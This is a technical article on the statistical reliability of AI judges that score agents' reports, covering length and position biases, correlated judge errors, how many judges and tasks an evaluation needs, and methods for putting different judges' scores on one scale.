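*RubricAtlas* allows a test of whether a judge favors its own reports, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was both an agent and a judge. After adjusting for report length, Wang and colleagues estimated that the agent gained 0.4 points from having DeepSeek as the judge instead of GPT, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 2.1. This is no clear sign of favoritism, but the interval includes a gain of two points, which would be enough to change the order of several agents.

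Dubois and colleagues model how length affects a judge's choice between two answers. In their model, the chance that a judge prefers the first answer depends on the judge, the agents that wrote the two answers, and the difference in length. Each judge has its own length effect, estimated partly from the other judges' results. The same length term can be added to a model of ordinary scores.

Longer reports may score higher because they are more complete, so a positive length effect does not prove bias. In the *RubricAtlas* data, reports twice as long scored about 6 points higher with the DeepSeek judge and 4 points higher with the GPT judge. To test whether length itself raised scores, *RubricAtlas* added irrelevant text to 30 reports, making them 40% longer. Compared with rescoring the unchanged reports, this raised scores by 1.1 points with the DeepSeek judge and 0.8 with the GPT judge,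 and both intervals included zero. If length alone caused the DeepSeek judge's higher scores, the extra text should have added about 3.1 points. The interval for that judge extends to 3.2, so the test does not rule out a modest reward for length.

Regression can also explain why agreement looks poor. In one simulated example by Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that works for more than two judges, was below zero, which normally indicates strong disagreement. Most of the disagreement came from people giving consistently higher scores than the AI judge. Removing these differences in severity made alpha much higher.

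### Practical traps

Saved responses can make a judge look perfectly consistent. Some evaluation software stores the reply to each request and returns the stored copy when the request is repeated. Every repeated score then matches the first, so the estimated rescoring noise is zero. Evaluators should turn this feature off for a pilot and check whether the judge's written explanations differ between repeats. Prompt caching, which AI companies offer to avoid processing the same input twice, doesn't cause this problem because the model still writes a new reply.

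Setting the temperature to 0 can also hide noise without making the scores more accurate, since a judge may repeat the same mistake. As with agents, it does not reliably remove the noise. When Yagubyan's judges repeatedly chose between two answers at the default temperature, an average of about 14% of verdicts went against the majority. At temperature 0, this fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini but only to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The pilot should use the same settings as the real evaluation.

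Repeated judging with one prompt doesn't measure how much the prompt's wording affects scores. Yagubyan rewrote the judge's instructions without changing their meaning, and the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. To measure that effect, an evaluator has to include several versions of the prompt in the pilot.

If judging has several steps, each repeat has to include all of them. For example, a pilot that reuses the passages selected in the first scoring doesn't measure how much that selection varies.

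Missing scores can hide a judge's failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned unusable marks for 30 of Zhu's 210 answers, including every answer to two questions. Its error rate was 4.7% on the remaining answers, but would be 18.3% over all 210 if every unusable mark counted as wrong. Evaluators should report how many scores are missing and whether they come mainly from particular tasks or agents.

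## Choosing how many judges and which scoring format

An analyst can use a pilot that measures how much judges differ to work out how many judges the full evaluation needs. The method comes from generalizability theory, which is used in educational testing to split a score into its parts. The analyst first runs a generalizability study (G study), which estimates the variance of each part from the pilot. The analyst then uses those variances in a decision study (D study) to predict the reliability of untested designs, such as one with three judges and 60 tasks.

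*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* applies both steps to 120 student texts, each scored by two human raters and seven AI models. The human raters were more reliable overall, and combining human and AI scores improved reliability.

### Predicting the reliability of a design

Suppose several agents attempt the same tasks and every judge scores every report once. The error variance of one agent's mean score is then

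error variance = agent-by-task / tasks + run-to-run / (tasks × runs) + agent-by-judge / judges + rescoring noise / (tasks × runs × judges)

where "runs" means runs per task. Each variance shrinks with the number of separate draws behind the average. A new task brings new runs and new scorings, and it also tests the agent's strengths and gaps in a new place, so more tasks shrink three of the four terms. But a judge who likes an agent's style will like it on every task. Only more judges reduce the agent-by-judge term.

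Shared task difficulty and judge severity are left out because they cancel when agents are compared. Anyone reporting one agent's score on its own has to add them back, with shared difficulty divided by the number of tasks and severity divided by the number of judges.

The table applies the formula to the invented example, with two runs per task. The difference between two agents' average scores includes the errors in both, so the significance threshold is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance).

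| Design (invented example) | Agent-by-task | Runs | Agent-by-judge | Rescoring noise | Error variance | Significance threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 tasks, one judge | 1.20 | 1.07 | 4.00 | 0.27 | 6.53 | 7.1 |
| 30 tasks, two judges | 1.20 | 1.07 | 2.00 | 0.13 | 4.40 | 5.8 |
| 30 tasks, three judges | 1.20 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.09 | 3.69 | 5.3 |
| Unlimited tasks, one judge | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 5.5 |

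Three judges with 30 tasks therefore do better than one judge with unlimited tasks. A single judge would need 190 tasks to match two judges on 30. Having the same judge score every report twice would lower the threshold only from 7.1 to 7.0.

The same error variance gives the reliability coefficient:

reliability coefficient = agent variance / (agent variance + error variance)

Here the agent variance is the variance of the agents' true averages. If it is 25 in the invented example (a standard deviation of 5 points), the coefficient is 0.79 with one judge, 0.85 with two and 0.87 with three. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the minimum for a reliable comparison. With one judge, adding tasks can't raise the coefficient above 25/(25 + 4), or 0.86, because the agent-by-judge variance of 4 remains in the error.

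Like KR-20, the coefficient depends on how much the agents in the test differ. If the agents' true averages had a standard deviation of only 2 points, the coefficient with one judge would be 0.38, even though the judge, the tasks and the 7.1-point threshold wouldn't change. Zhu therefore criticises a paper for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. The significance threshold doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent variance, which is also hard to estimate from a few dozen agents.

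Adding tasks has the same limited effect whenever an evaluation samples only a few of something else. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* applies the method to pass/fail leaderboards, where the limiting factor is the number of scaffolds. The coefficient for ranking the underlying language models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 across benchmarks, and unlimited tasks would raise it by at most about 0.10. The coefficient for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold ranged from 0.94 to 0.99.

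### A study with 350,000 judgments

Anand measured these variances for AI judges. Nine judges scored each answer from 42 systems (14 language models with three prompt settings each) three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompts came from three public benchmarks of chat questions (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a fourth set that Anand selected because systems' scores on those prompts differed widely.

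With 30 prompts, each scored once by one judge, the smallest significant score difference ranged from 0.58 points on AlpacaEval 2 to 1.24 on the selected prompts. The table shows the highest coefficient one judge could reach with unlimited prompts, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.8 with 30 prompts and three scorings each. Anand's main results use the six current judges, which come from two companies, and exclude the weak, outdated and duplicate ones.

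| Prompts | Limit for one judge (six current judges) | Judges needed for 0.8 | Limit for one judge (all nine) | Judges needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Selected prompts | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

In the data from the six current judges, a single judge is enough for two of the four sets. On MT-Bench, Anand concludes that a single current judge can't reach 0.8 with any number of prompts, but the 95% interval for the highest value one judge could reach runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true limit could be above or below 0.8.

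These coefficients also describe systems that differ widely in quality. Among ten leading models, real differences between the models made up only 2.8% of the variance in scores on MT-Bench and 15.7% on Arena-Hard. Choosing prompts that separate systems raises the coefficient, but the average then measures performance on those prompts, not on a typical user's requests.

Better scoring instructions helped more than extra prompts. Anand's main test used one general set of instructions for all four sets. MT-Bench has its own instructions, with a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding questions. With the same systems, prompts and judges, switching to the MT-Bench instructions raised the limit for one judge from 0.62 to 0.80 and reduced the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 from 18 to 3. The wording, scale and reference answers changed together,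 so it is unclear which of them helped.

Even with the better instructions, adding prompts was a poor substitute for adding judges. Two judges with 30 prompts reached a coefficient of 0.75, while one judge needed 77 prompts to reach it. Reaching 0.78 took either three judges with 30 prompts or one judge with 209. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of prompts, because the limit for a single judge was 0.798.

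Anand compared AI and human ratings of one aspect of quality in an older dataset of text summaries. The agent-by-judge variance, relative to the real differences between systems, was 0.07 to 0.13 for AI judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers. An evaluator would therefore need more human judges than AI judges to reach the same coefficient.

These figures all come from short texts, so they may not carry over to agents. A research agent's reports probably vary more from run to run than a chatbot's answers do, and judges may disagree more about a long report than about a few paragraphs.

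### Rubric scores and pairwise choices

In the studies above, the judge reads one answer and scores it against a rubric, a written description of what earns a high or low score. The main alternative is pairwise scoring, where the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. An agent's score is then its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins.

Anand tested the pairwise format by comparing each of 12 systems with GPT-4o-mini on 24 prompts. Four judges made every comparison twice in each order. The limit for one judge was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.00. Without the oldest models, it was still 0.95 to 0.97. Anand concludes that the low limits elsewhere in the study come from rubric scoring and not from AI judges as such.

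The pairwise advantage may be smaller than that suggests. Anand compares the pairwise results with rubric limits of 0.60 to 0.80, but the six current judges reached 0.83 to 0.93 on three of the four sets. Without the oldest models, the interval for the pairwise test extends down to 0.82, overlapping those results.

A coefficient near 1 also doesn't mean the test can detect small differences. The systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, which made the judges' disagreements look small by comparison. With one judge, the significance threshold was still 19.1 percentage points on 30 prompts and 9.8 on 805.

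Pairwise scoring adds a bias toward the answer shown first. On average, systems won 8.6 percentage points more often when their answer came first. This advantage had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across systems and reached 25 points for one, so an analyst can't remove it by subtracting a constant. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results, which doubles the number of judging calls.

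Judges may also be more easily distracted when they compare two answers directly. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of MT-Bench answers and rewrote the one that the judge had ranked lower to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately.

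In another test, judges assessed only whether two answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers followed all of them, so the correct result was a tie. Judges gave tied scores in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored each answer separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when they compared the answers directly. The four judges were Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, the smallest with 3 billion parameters, and current judges may be harder to distract.

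This is another possible explanation for Anand's high pairwise coefficient. If every judge prefers the more confident answer, the judges will agree and the coefficient will be high, whether or not that answer is better.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) found that pairwise choices ranked academic papers no better than direct scores did. GPT-4o-mini read the abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Its direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with human reviewers' scores, compared with 0.41 for a ranking calculated from its pairwise choices with the Elo system used in chess.

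Nearly all the direct scores (97%) fell between 6 and 8 out of 10. With a pass mark of 6, direct scoring therefore rejected only 4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the Elo ratings rejected 66%. Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on all 11,513 scored submissions, setting each method's pass mark to reject the same share of papers as the reviewers did. In this test, direct scoring agreed slightly better with the reviewers' decisions than the Elo ratings did and used about a quarter as many calls.

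Clustered scores matter less for comparing agents, because a shift that affects all agents equally cancels out. Two reports on the same task are also easier to compare than two papers on different subjects, so pairwise scoring may work better for agents than it did for conference papers.

Order effects also occur with rubrics. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that AI judges tend to choose score options at particular positions in the rubric's list. When a prompt covers several criteria, their order also changes the scores. Using a few random orderings of the options reduced the resulting error for most models.

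An evaluator who needs a mean score on a stable scale should use a rubric. Pairwise scoring in both orders is a useful second test when two agents have similar scores, especially if the evaluator also checks whether the winner's reports are simply longer or more assertive.

### Published improvements and the significance threshold

Anand also surveyed papers from 2024 to 2026 to see whether the improvements they report are large enough to detect. A search found 628 papers, and 227 of a random sample of 320 used an AI judge to compare systems. An AI model extracted the details, and a person who separately checked 30 papers agreed with it on 88% of the answers.

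Sixty papers reported an improvement that Anand could convert to a scale from 0 to 5, and the median improvement was 0.28 points. In Anand's own data, the significance thresholds with one judge and each benchmark's usual number of prompts ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. Between 60% and 73% of the improvements fell below the threshold, depending on which public benchmark's threshold Anand applied. Anand treats this range as an upper bound because most of the papers used other benchmarks, whose thresholds are unknown.

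All 17 improvements reported on MT-Bench were smaller than its threshold of 0.54 points for 80 questions, and their median was 0.17. That threshold comes from the nine-judge panel and the general scoring instructions. If real differences between systems are about as large with the six current judges as with the nine, the threshold would be about 0.4 by Anand's figures. That is still more than twice the median improvement, but some of the 17 might be at least that large.

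The threshold also assumes that a paper's claim is about judges in general, and it would be lower for a claim about one named judge. Many papers compare two versions of the same model, whose answers probably have a similar style, so a judge's preference for that style would partly cancel out in the comparison. The survey therefore shows only that a different judge might not confirm the 17 improvements, which may still be real.

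Another 53 papers reported win rates, with a median improvement of 7.0 percentage points. That is less than the 8.6-point advantage of being shown first. Even with both orders averaged, 37 of the 53 improvements were below the threshold for one judge, and 27 were below that for two judges.

Many papers leave out what a reader would need to check such claims.

| Information | Share of the 227 papers |
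|---|---|
| Name of the judge model | 91% |
| Number of test items | 70% |
| Any measure of uncertainty | 46% |
| Exact version of the judge | 39% |
| Whether the researchers repeated the evaluation | 20% |
| Control for the order of answers | 16% |

The last figure understates good practice because only pairwise evaluations need to control the order. The figure for repetition is probably too high because it includes papers that repeated a comparison only to swap the order. About a third of the papers omit the judge's name or the number of items, so nobody can calculate even a rough threshold for them.

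### When judges make the same mistakes

A panel is less informative than its size suggests if its members tend to be wrong about the same things. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges, which averaged 0.391. The effective number of judges is

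k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation)

where k is the actual number. For this panel it is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, so the average error rate of these nine judges varies as much as that of about two independent judges would. With the same correlation, even an unlimited panel would count as only 1/0.391, or 2.6. The first five judges already count as almost 2.0.

The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, while independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8% on these questions and beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points on two other sets, but an evaluator can identify the best judge only by checking against known answers. Excluding one method with unstable results, more elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered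 at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar correlation, 0.36, among 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, that checked product descriptions. Their 21 votes count as about 2.6 independent votes. Here the majority did better than any single judge, but the test somewhat favored the majority because the researchers accepted most labels without human review when the majority agreed with them.

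Stronger judges can share even more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with a known better one. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, which makes the effective number of independent judges 1.4 rather than 3. A panel of 11 that also included weaker models had an effective number of 3.8, but its majority vote was right less often (91.5% of the time) than that of the three strong judges (93.3%). The effective number measures how much the judges' errors overlap, so it can be low simply because the judges make few mistakes and make them on the hardest cases.

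Ignoring the overlap can make a difference look significant when it isn't. An example is treating ten judges' votes on 100 pairs of answers as 1,000 independent votes. In one category of questions, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79% of resampled tests this way, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once. As with repeated runs, the solution is to average the votes on each pair before running the test.

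### From verdicts to mean scores

The formula for the effective number of judges doesn't require errors to be all-or-nothing, although both Kohli and Hossain et al. worked with verdicts that were either right or wrong. Hossain et al. derive it from the variance of an average. If k errors each have variance V and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is (V/k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r). Dividing V by this variance gives the effective number of judges.

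For scores from 0 to 100, the formula holds if the judges' errors have similar variances and similar correlations, and the final score is a plain average. A judge's error is the difference between its score and a trusted score, such as an expert panel's. The correlation between judges' raw scores can't replace the correlation between their errors, since good judges agree largely because some reports are better than others.

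The correlation also has to be between the judges' errors that remain in the mean score. Two judges may both overrate a report because it contains a convincing false claim, but such shared mistakes tend to cancel over many tasks if they are unrelated from task to task. A shared liking for one agent's style remains in the mean however many tasks are averaged. Kohli's correlation of 0.391 comes from individual questions, so an analyst can't use it to reduce the effective number of judges behind an agent's mean score.

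Suppose that, in the invented example, a comparison with experts showed that each judge's error about an agent has a variance of 8. Of this, 4 is common to all the judges, and the other 4 is the agent-by-judge variance from the original example. The correlation between the judges' errors is then 4/8 = 0.5, so three judges count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 independent judges. They contribute 8/1.5, or about 5.3, to the error variance, which is the shared 4 plus a third of the other 4.

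A pilot without experts would estimate only the part of the agent-by-judge variance that is specific to individual judges. An analyst should therefore divide that estimate by the actual number of judges, because dividing by the effective number would count the overlap between judges twice.

With three judges, the resulting threshold of 5.3 points applies to claims about the average opinion of AI judges of this kind. For claims about the experts' opinion, the judges' shared error raises the threshold to 7.7 points, and adding more AI judges could not lower it below 6.9 on these 30 tasks.

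In Anand's test on text summaries, going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96. Agreement with three experts' ranking of the systems, measured by Kendall's tau, rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and then stopped improving.

Using judges from different companies helps somewhat. In one of Anand's tests, judges from different model families disagreed about systems 2.2 times as much as judges from the same family. Scarinci and colleagues got 91.8% accuracy from three families with one prompt each, and 89.9% from one family with three prompts. But Kohli found error correlations of 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference. Judges from different companies may make the same mistakes, so an evaluator has to measure how much their errors overlap.

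### What to spend on first

The first step is to improve the scoring instructions, because this takes little effort and benefits every later score. A small pilot with several judges can compare two or three versions of the rubric and provide the variances for the formula.

The next step is to divide the reports among several judges. Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges in a fixed order so that each scores the same number of reports. They simulated evaluations of five models on MT-Bench with five judging calls per question and compared each ranking with the full panel's. When one judge did all the scoring, the wrong model came first 51% of the time. This fell to 27% when all five judges scored the same answer to each question, and to 20% when each judge scored a different answer.

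The last comparison treats new answers as free, but running an agent may cost far more than judging its answers. Rotating judges is still worthwhile with a fixed number of runs, because it needs no more scores than using a single judge. The table shows the effect in the invented example, with 30 tasks and two runs per task. Both agents' reports on a task have to go to the same judges so that the judges' severity still cancels out of the comparison.

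| Judging plan (invented example) | Scores per agent | Significance threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 60 | 7.1 |
| One judge scores every report twice | 120 | 7.0 |
| Two judges score every report | 120 | 5.8 |
| Three judges in rotation | 60 | 5.5 |
| Three judges score every report | 180 | 5.3 |
| Six judges in rotation | 60 | 5.0 |

In the example, six judges who take turns, with one judge per report, give a more reliable average than three judges who each score every report, and they produce a third as many scores. This requires six good judges, since a weak one adds disagreement without adding information. The example also assumes that judges don't disagree about particular tasks. Where they do, getting several scores per report is more valuable.

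Part of the budget should then go to expert scores for a sample of reports, to catch errors that all the AI judges share.

After that, money is usually better spent on more tasks than on more scores per report. Suppose a run costs as much as ten scorings and the tasks already exist. Having all six judges score every report would cost about the same as going from 30 tasks to 43. The extra scores would lower the threshold from 5.0 points to 4.8, and the extra tasks would lower it to 4.3.

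Adding prompts or judges takes priority over having the same judge score a response again. Anand searched for the best way to divide a fixed number of judging calls, and the best plan never included a second scoring by the same judge. With 120 calls per system on MT-Bench, the best plan was 30 prompts and four judges, and with 1,080 calls it was 108 prompts and ten judges.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports a similar result for AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots' answers are safe. Going from one judge and one prompt to three judges with three versions of the prompt would reduce the standard error by 49% and cost nine times as much. Using five versions and eight repeats of each scoring would cost 120 times as much as the original and reduce the standard error by only about 5% more.

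## Putting scores from different judges on one scale

If different judges score different agents, the gap between the agents' averages can reflect how strict the judges are instead of how well the agents did. In the invented pilot with three judges, agent A averaged 59 with judge 3 and agent C averaged 60 with judge 1. Those two averages alone would make C look slightly better, but each judge scored A at least 8 points higher than C.

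### Giving every judge every agent

Scores need the least adjustment when every judge scores every agent, on the same tasks and equally often. Each agent's mean score then includes the same mix of strict and lenient judges, so the judges' severity cancels when one mean is subtracted from another and doesn't have to be estimated. The judges can also take turns, as in the rotation described earlier, if the same judge scores every agent's reports on a given task.

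Researchers in machine translation have used this design for years. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), each professional rater scored about the same number of segments from every translation system. The raters' averages differed from the mean by up to 20% for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English, but every system got about the same mix of strict and lenient raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compares how stable the ranking of systems is under different ways of assigning raters.

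Balance is hard to maintain. The same judges have to score an agent added six months later, but by then the provider of an AI judge may have changed or withdrawn it. The evaluator then has to adjust the scores.

### Subtracting an offset

A judge's offset is the judge's average minus the panel's average on the same reports. The correction is

adjusted score = score − offset

In the pilot, the panel averaged 62 and judges 1, 2 and 3 averaged 67, 64 and 55, so their offsets are +5, +2 and −7. Subtracting these offsets changes agent A's 59 from judge 3 to 66 and agent C's 60 from judge 1 to 55. A now leads by 11 points, close to the 12-point lead from all three judges together.

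Offsets between AI judges can be large. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference for papers written mainly by AI agents. Three AI reviewers with identical instructions each scored the same 253 papers on a scale of 1 to 6.

| Reviewer | Average score | Offset | A score of 4 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | −0.88 | 4.9 |
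| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.00 | −0.18 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | +1.05 | 2.9 |

A 4 was therefore a high score from GPT-5 and slightly below average from Gemini. The offsets did not affect the ranking of papers, because all three reviewers scored every paper and so each paper's average shifted by the same amount. With only two reviewers per paper, the offsets would have mattered a good deal, since a typical paper would have averaged 2.65 from GPT-5 and Claude but 3.6 from Claude and Gemini. The conference sent only papers averaging at least 4.0 to human experts.

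Subtracting an offset assumes that a judge is equally strict across the whole scale. That can't be quite right here, because a 6 from GPT-5 would become 6.9, which is above the maximum. Subtracting an offset also doesn't change the correlation between the reviewers' scores, which averaged only 0.48, so the judges still disagree about particular papers. The panel's average is not a correct standard either. On the 79 papers that a human expert also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the human's by an average of 0.91 points and Gemini's by 2.73.

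An anchor set is a set of results that two or more judges have scored, which lets an analyst relate their scales. It should include many agents, because a judge's bias for or against one agent's style doesn't average out over that agent's reports. In the invented example, the difference between two judges' scores for one report has a variance of 2 × (4 + 16) = 40 around the difference in severity that the analyst wants to estimate. Ten shared reports from ten different agents would give an estimate with a standard error of √(40/10), or 2.0 points. With ten reports by a single agent, the standard error would be 3.3 points.

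### When judges saw different reports

Some panels don't use shared reports and instead shift each judge's scores until all the judges have the same average. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration with confidence*, object that one judge may have received better work. Suppose judge 1 averages 70 on one pile of reports and judge 2 averages 60 on another. Judge 2 may be ten points more severe, the second pile may be ten points worse, or the gap may be a mixture of the two. Equalising the averages treats the whole gap as severity, so it removes any difference in average quality between the piles.

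Random assignment gives judges reports of equal average quality in the long run, but small piles still differ by chance. If the variance of the agents' true averages in the invented example is 25, the quality of a single report has a variance of 25 + 108 + 36 + 64 = 233, and the average quality of n random reports has a variance of 233/n. With three reports per judge, that is 78, about twice the severity variance of 36, so equalising the judges' averages would usually add more error than it removed. The two variances are about equal at six or seven reports. With 30 reports per judge, the variance from chance differences is only 8, and the correction is clearly worthwhile.

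*Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) reports that conference reviewers typically get one to six papers each. It quotes John Langford, program chair of the machine learning conference ICML in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and found it "significantly harmful".

### Standardising by mean and spread

Judges can also differ in how much of the scale they use. Standardising allows for this by measuring each score's distance from the judge's own average in units of the judge's own standard deviation:

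standardised score = (score − judge's average) / judge's standard deviation

*ELQA* (2022), a project on questions about the English language, standardised its raters' scores because some raters may be more generous than others even when they rank the answers the same way. The paper notes that this calculation ignores which answers belong to the same question, so it does not directly measure which of a question's answers a rater preferred.

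Standardising can change the result of a comparison. In one test in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025), raw averages put the system Lan-Bridge first, but standardised averages gave a different ranking.

Standardising needs more data than correcting for an offset, because a standard deviation is hard to estimate. With ten scores per judge, the estimate is typically off by about 24%, and with three, by about half. In the invented pilot, all the judges use the scale in the same way, but by chance judge 1's averages for the three agents have a standard deviation of 8.9 points and judge 3's have one of 4.0. Standardising would add error here, because it would give a 4-point lead from judge 3 as much weight as a 9-point lead from judge 1.

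Standardising also causes trouble when judges have unequal piles of reports. If a judge's reports were all about equally good, the scores have a small standard deviation, so standardising turns trivial differences into large ones. A standardised score also depends on which other agents were tested. A score of 0.5 means half a standard deviation above that group's average, so adding three strong agents to the group can lower the others' scores.

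In a simulation, Ding and colleagues nevertheless found that standardising scores put fewer pairs of papers in the wrong order than plain averaging did. The simulation had 100 papers and 100 reviewers, each reviewing three papers. Each reviewer's score was the paper's true quality multiplied by a personal factor, plus a personal offset. If the conference already knew each reviewer's factor and offset, for instance from earlier conferences, the errors fell several times further.

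The simulated reviewers differed greatly from one another, which may explain why Langford's experience was so different. The variance of their offsets was half the variance of the papers' quality, compared with about 15% in the invented example. A tenth of the reviewers multiplied quality by about 0.1 or less, and another tenth by 2.3 or more. When reviewers differ this much, even a rough correction based on only three papers helps.

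### Using ranks instead of scores

Comparing ranks instead of scores avoids any assumption about how a judge uses the scale. For each task and judge, the analyst ranks the agents by score, then averages each agent's ranks over all tasks and judges. The ranks stay the same if a judge is strict or gives every report a score between 70 and 80, as long as better reports still get higher scores.

Using ranks requires each judge to score at least two agents' reports on the same task. Ranks also discard the sizes of the gaps between scores. Judge 2 in the pilot gave the three agents 68, 67 and 57, and the ranks 1, 2 and 3 make the one-point gap look the same as the ten-point gap. Ties are common with AI judges, which often give most reports one of a few scores. Ranks also can't correct for some judges getting stronger reports than others, because first place among weak reports counts as much as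 first place among strong ones.

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that judges' scores can be more informative than their rankings alone, even if their scales may be distorted in any way at all. Their simplest case has two papers and two reviewers, and each reviewer scores one paper, assigned at random. Neither reviewer ranks the two papers, so a method based on ranks can only guess which is better and is right half the time. Always choosing the paper with the higher score isn't reliably better, because one reviewer may give higher scores than the other whatever the paper. Wang and Shah show that no deterministic rule beats guessing in every possible case.

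A rule with some randomness does. It picks the higher-scoring paper with a probability that starts at one half and rises with the gap between the scores, for example

probability = ½ × (1 + gap / (1 + gap))

Suppose the papers' true qualities are 0.9 and 0.3. Reviewer 1 reports the true quality and reviewer 2 adds a full point to it. If reviewer 2 gets the better paper, the scores are 1.9 and 0.3, the gap is 1.6, and the rule picks the better paper 81% of the time. If reviewer 2 gets the worse paper, the scores are 0.9 and 1.3. The worse paper then leads by 0.4, and the rule picks the better paper 36% of the time. On average, the rule is right 58% of the time. It does better than chance because reviewer 2's paper, which always scores higher, leads by more when it is also the better one.

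The proof depends on assigning the papers at random, and the advantage is small. In a simulation with one biased reviewer, the best version of the rule was right about 55% of the time. When both reviewers were perfectly calibrated, it was right only about 62% of the time, whereas choosing the higher score would always have been right. The rule also decides partly at random, which makes it a poor fit for a leaderboard. Still, the proof shows that converting scores to ranks always discards some information, so the conversion makes sense only when the judges' scales look too irregular for a simpler correction.

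### Least squares for partly overlapping judges

Often each judge scores only some of the reports, but the judges' selections overlap. The analyst can then estimate the reports' values and the judges' offsets together, from the model

score = report's value + judge's offset + noise

The least-squares solution is the set of values and offsets with the smallest total squared noise. The analyst can find it by alternating between two steps. The first sets each report's value to the average of its scores after subtracting the current offsets, and the second sets each judge's offset to the average difference between the judge's scores and those values. The analyst repeats both until the numbers stop changing. Because adding a constant to every value and subtracting it from every offset would fit equally well, the analyst also requires the offsets to average zero. MacKay and colleagues trace the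 method to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who used it for crop trials in 1940.

In this invented case, two judges share one report.

| Report | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Plain average | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 70 | – | 70 | 65 |
| Q | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| R | – | 64 | 64 | 69 |

Judge 2 scored report Q ten points lower than judge 1 did, so the offsets are +5 and −5. After adjusting for them, report R moves ahead of report P. If only one judge had scored Q, the method would have no unique answer, because the analyst could raise the estimated scores of all of one judge's reports by any amount, shift that judge's offset to compensate, and fit the data just as well. More generally, shared reports have to link every judge to every other, directly or through other judges.

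A single shared report links two judges only weakly. With the example's variances, the estimated difference in severity between them has a standard error of √40, or 6.3 points. If two judges are linked only through a third, with one shared report per link, the standard error is √80, or 8.9 points. The actual difference in severity between two judges is typically √(2 × 36), or 8.5 points, so correcting for it through that chain would be no better than ignoring it. Ten shared reports per link, from ten different agents, would reduce the standard error from 8.9 to 2.8 points.

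MacKay and colleagues tested the method on 3,000 simulated items and 15 judges, whose offsets varied as much as the items' quality. With two judges per item, plain averages were off by about 10 points out of 100. Least squares needed two or three judges per item to reduce the error to 6 points, while plain averaging needed more than six judges. But each judge scored at least 400 items, so the offsets were easy to estimate.

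They also used realistic data based on a university's internal competition for research grants. Eleven assessors scored 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal, and the top ten proposals were to get funding. Switching from plain averages to least squares replaced four of the ten winners. Equalising the assessors' averages would have been a mistake, because it would have treated one of the more lenient assessors as strict. This assessor's scores averaged 61.0, compared with 66.9 overall, but other assessors scored the same proposals even lower, and least squares put this assessor's offset at +8.7.

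It is unclear whether the new winners were better. The method estimated 43 values and 10 independent offsets from only 86 scores, and the values had a typical uncertainty of 8.4 points. A statistical comparison of the models slightly favored plain averaging, but not by enough to settle the question. MacKay and colleagues conclude that only the top three proposals could be placed in the top ten with reasonable confidence, and that the competition needed a better plan for assigning assessors.

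*Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to reviewers who also stretch or compress the scale. One shared paper reveals the offset between two reviewers, but working out the stretch as well takes two shared papers of different quality. Tan and colleagues prove that, without noise, their method recovers the papers' relative quality exactly if groups of reviewers that share at least two papers can be merged, one merge after another, until one group covers all the papers. If two groups share too few papers, an organiser can ask a reviewer in one group to score more papers from the other.

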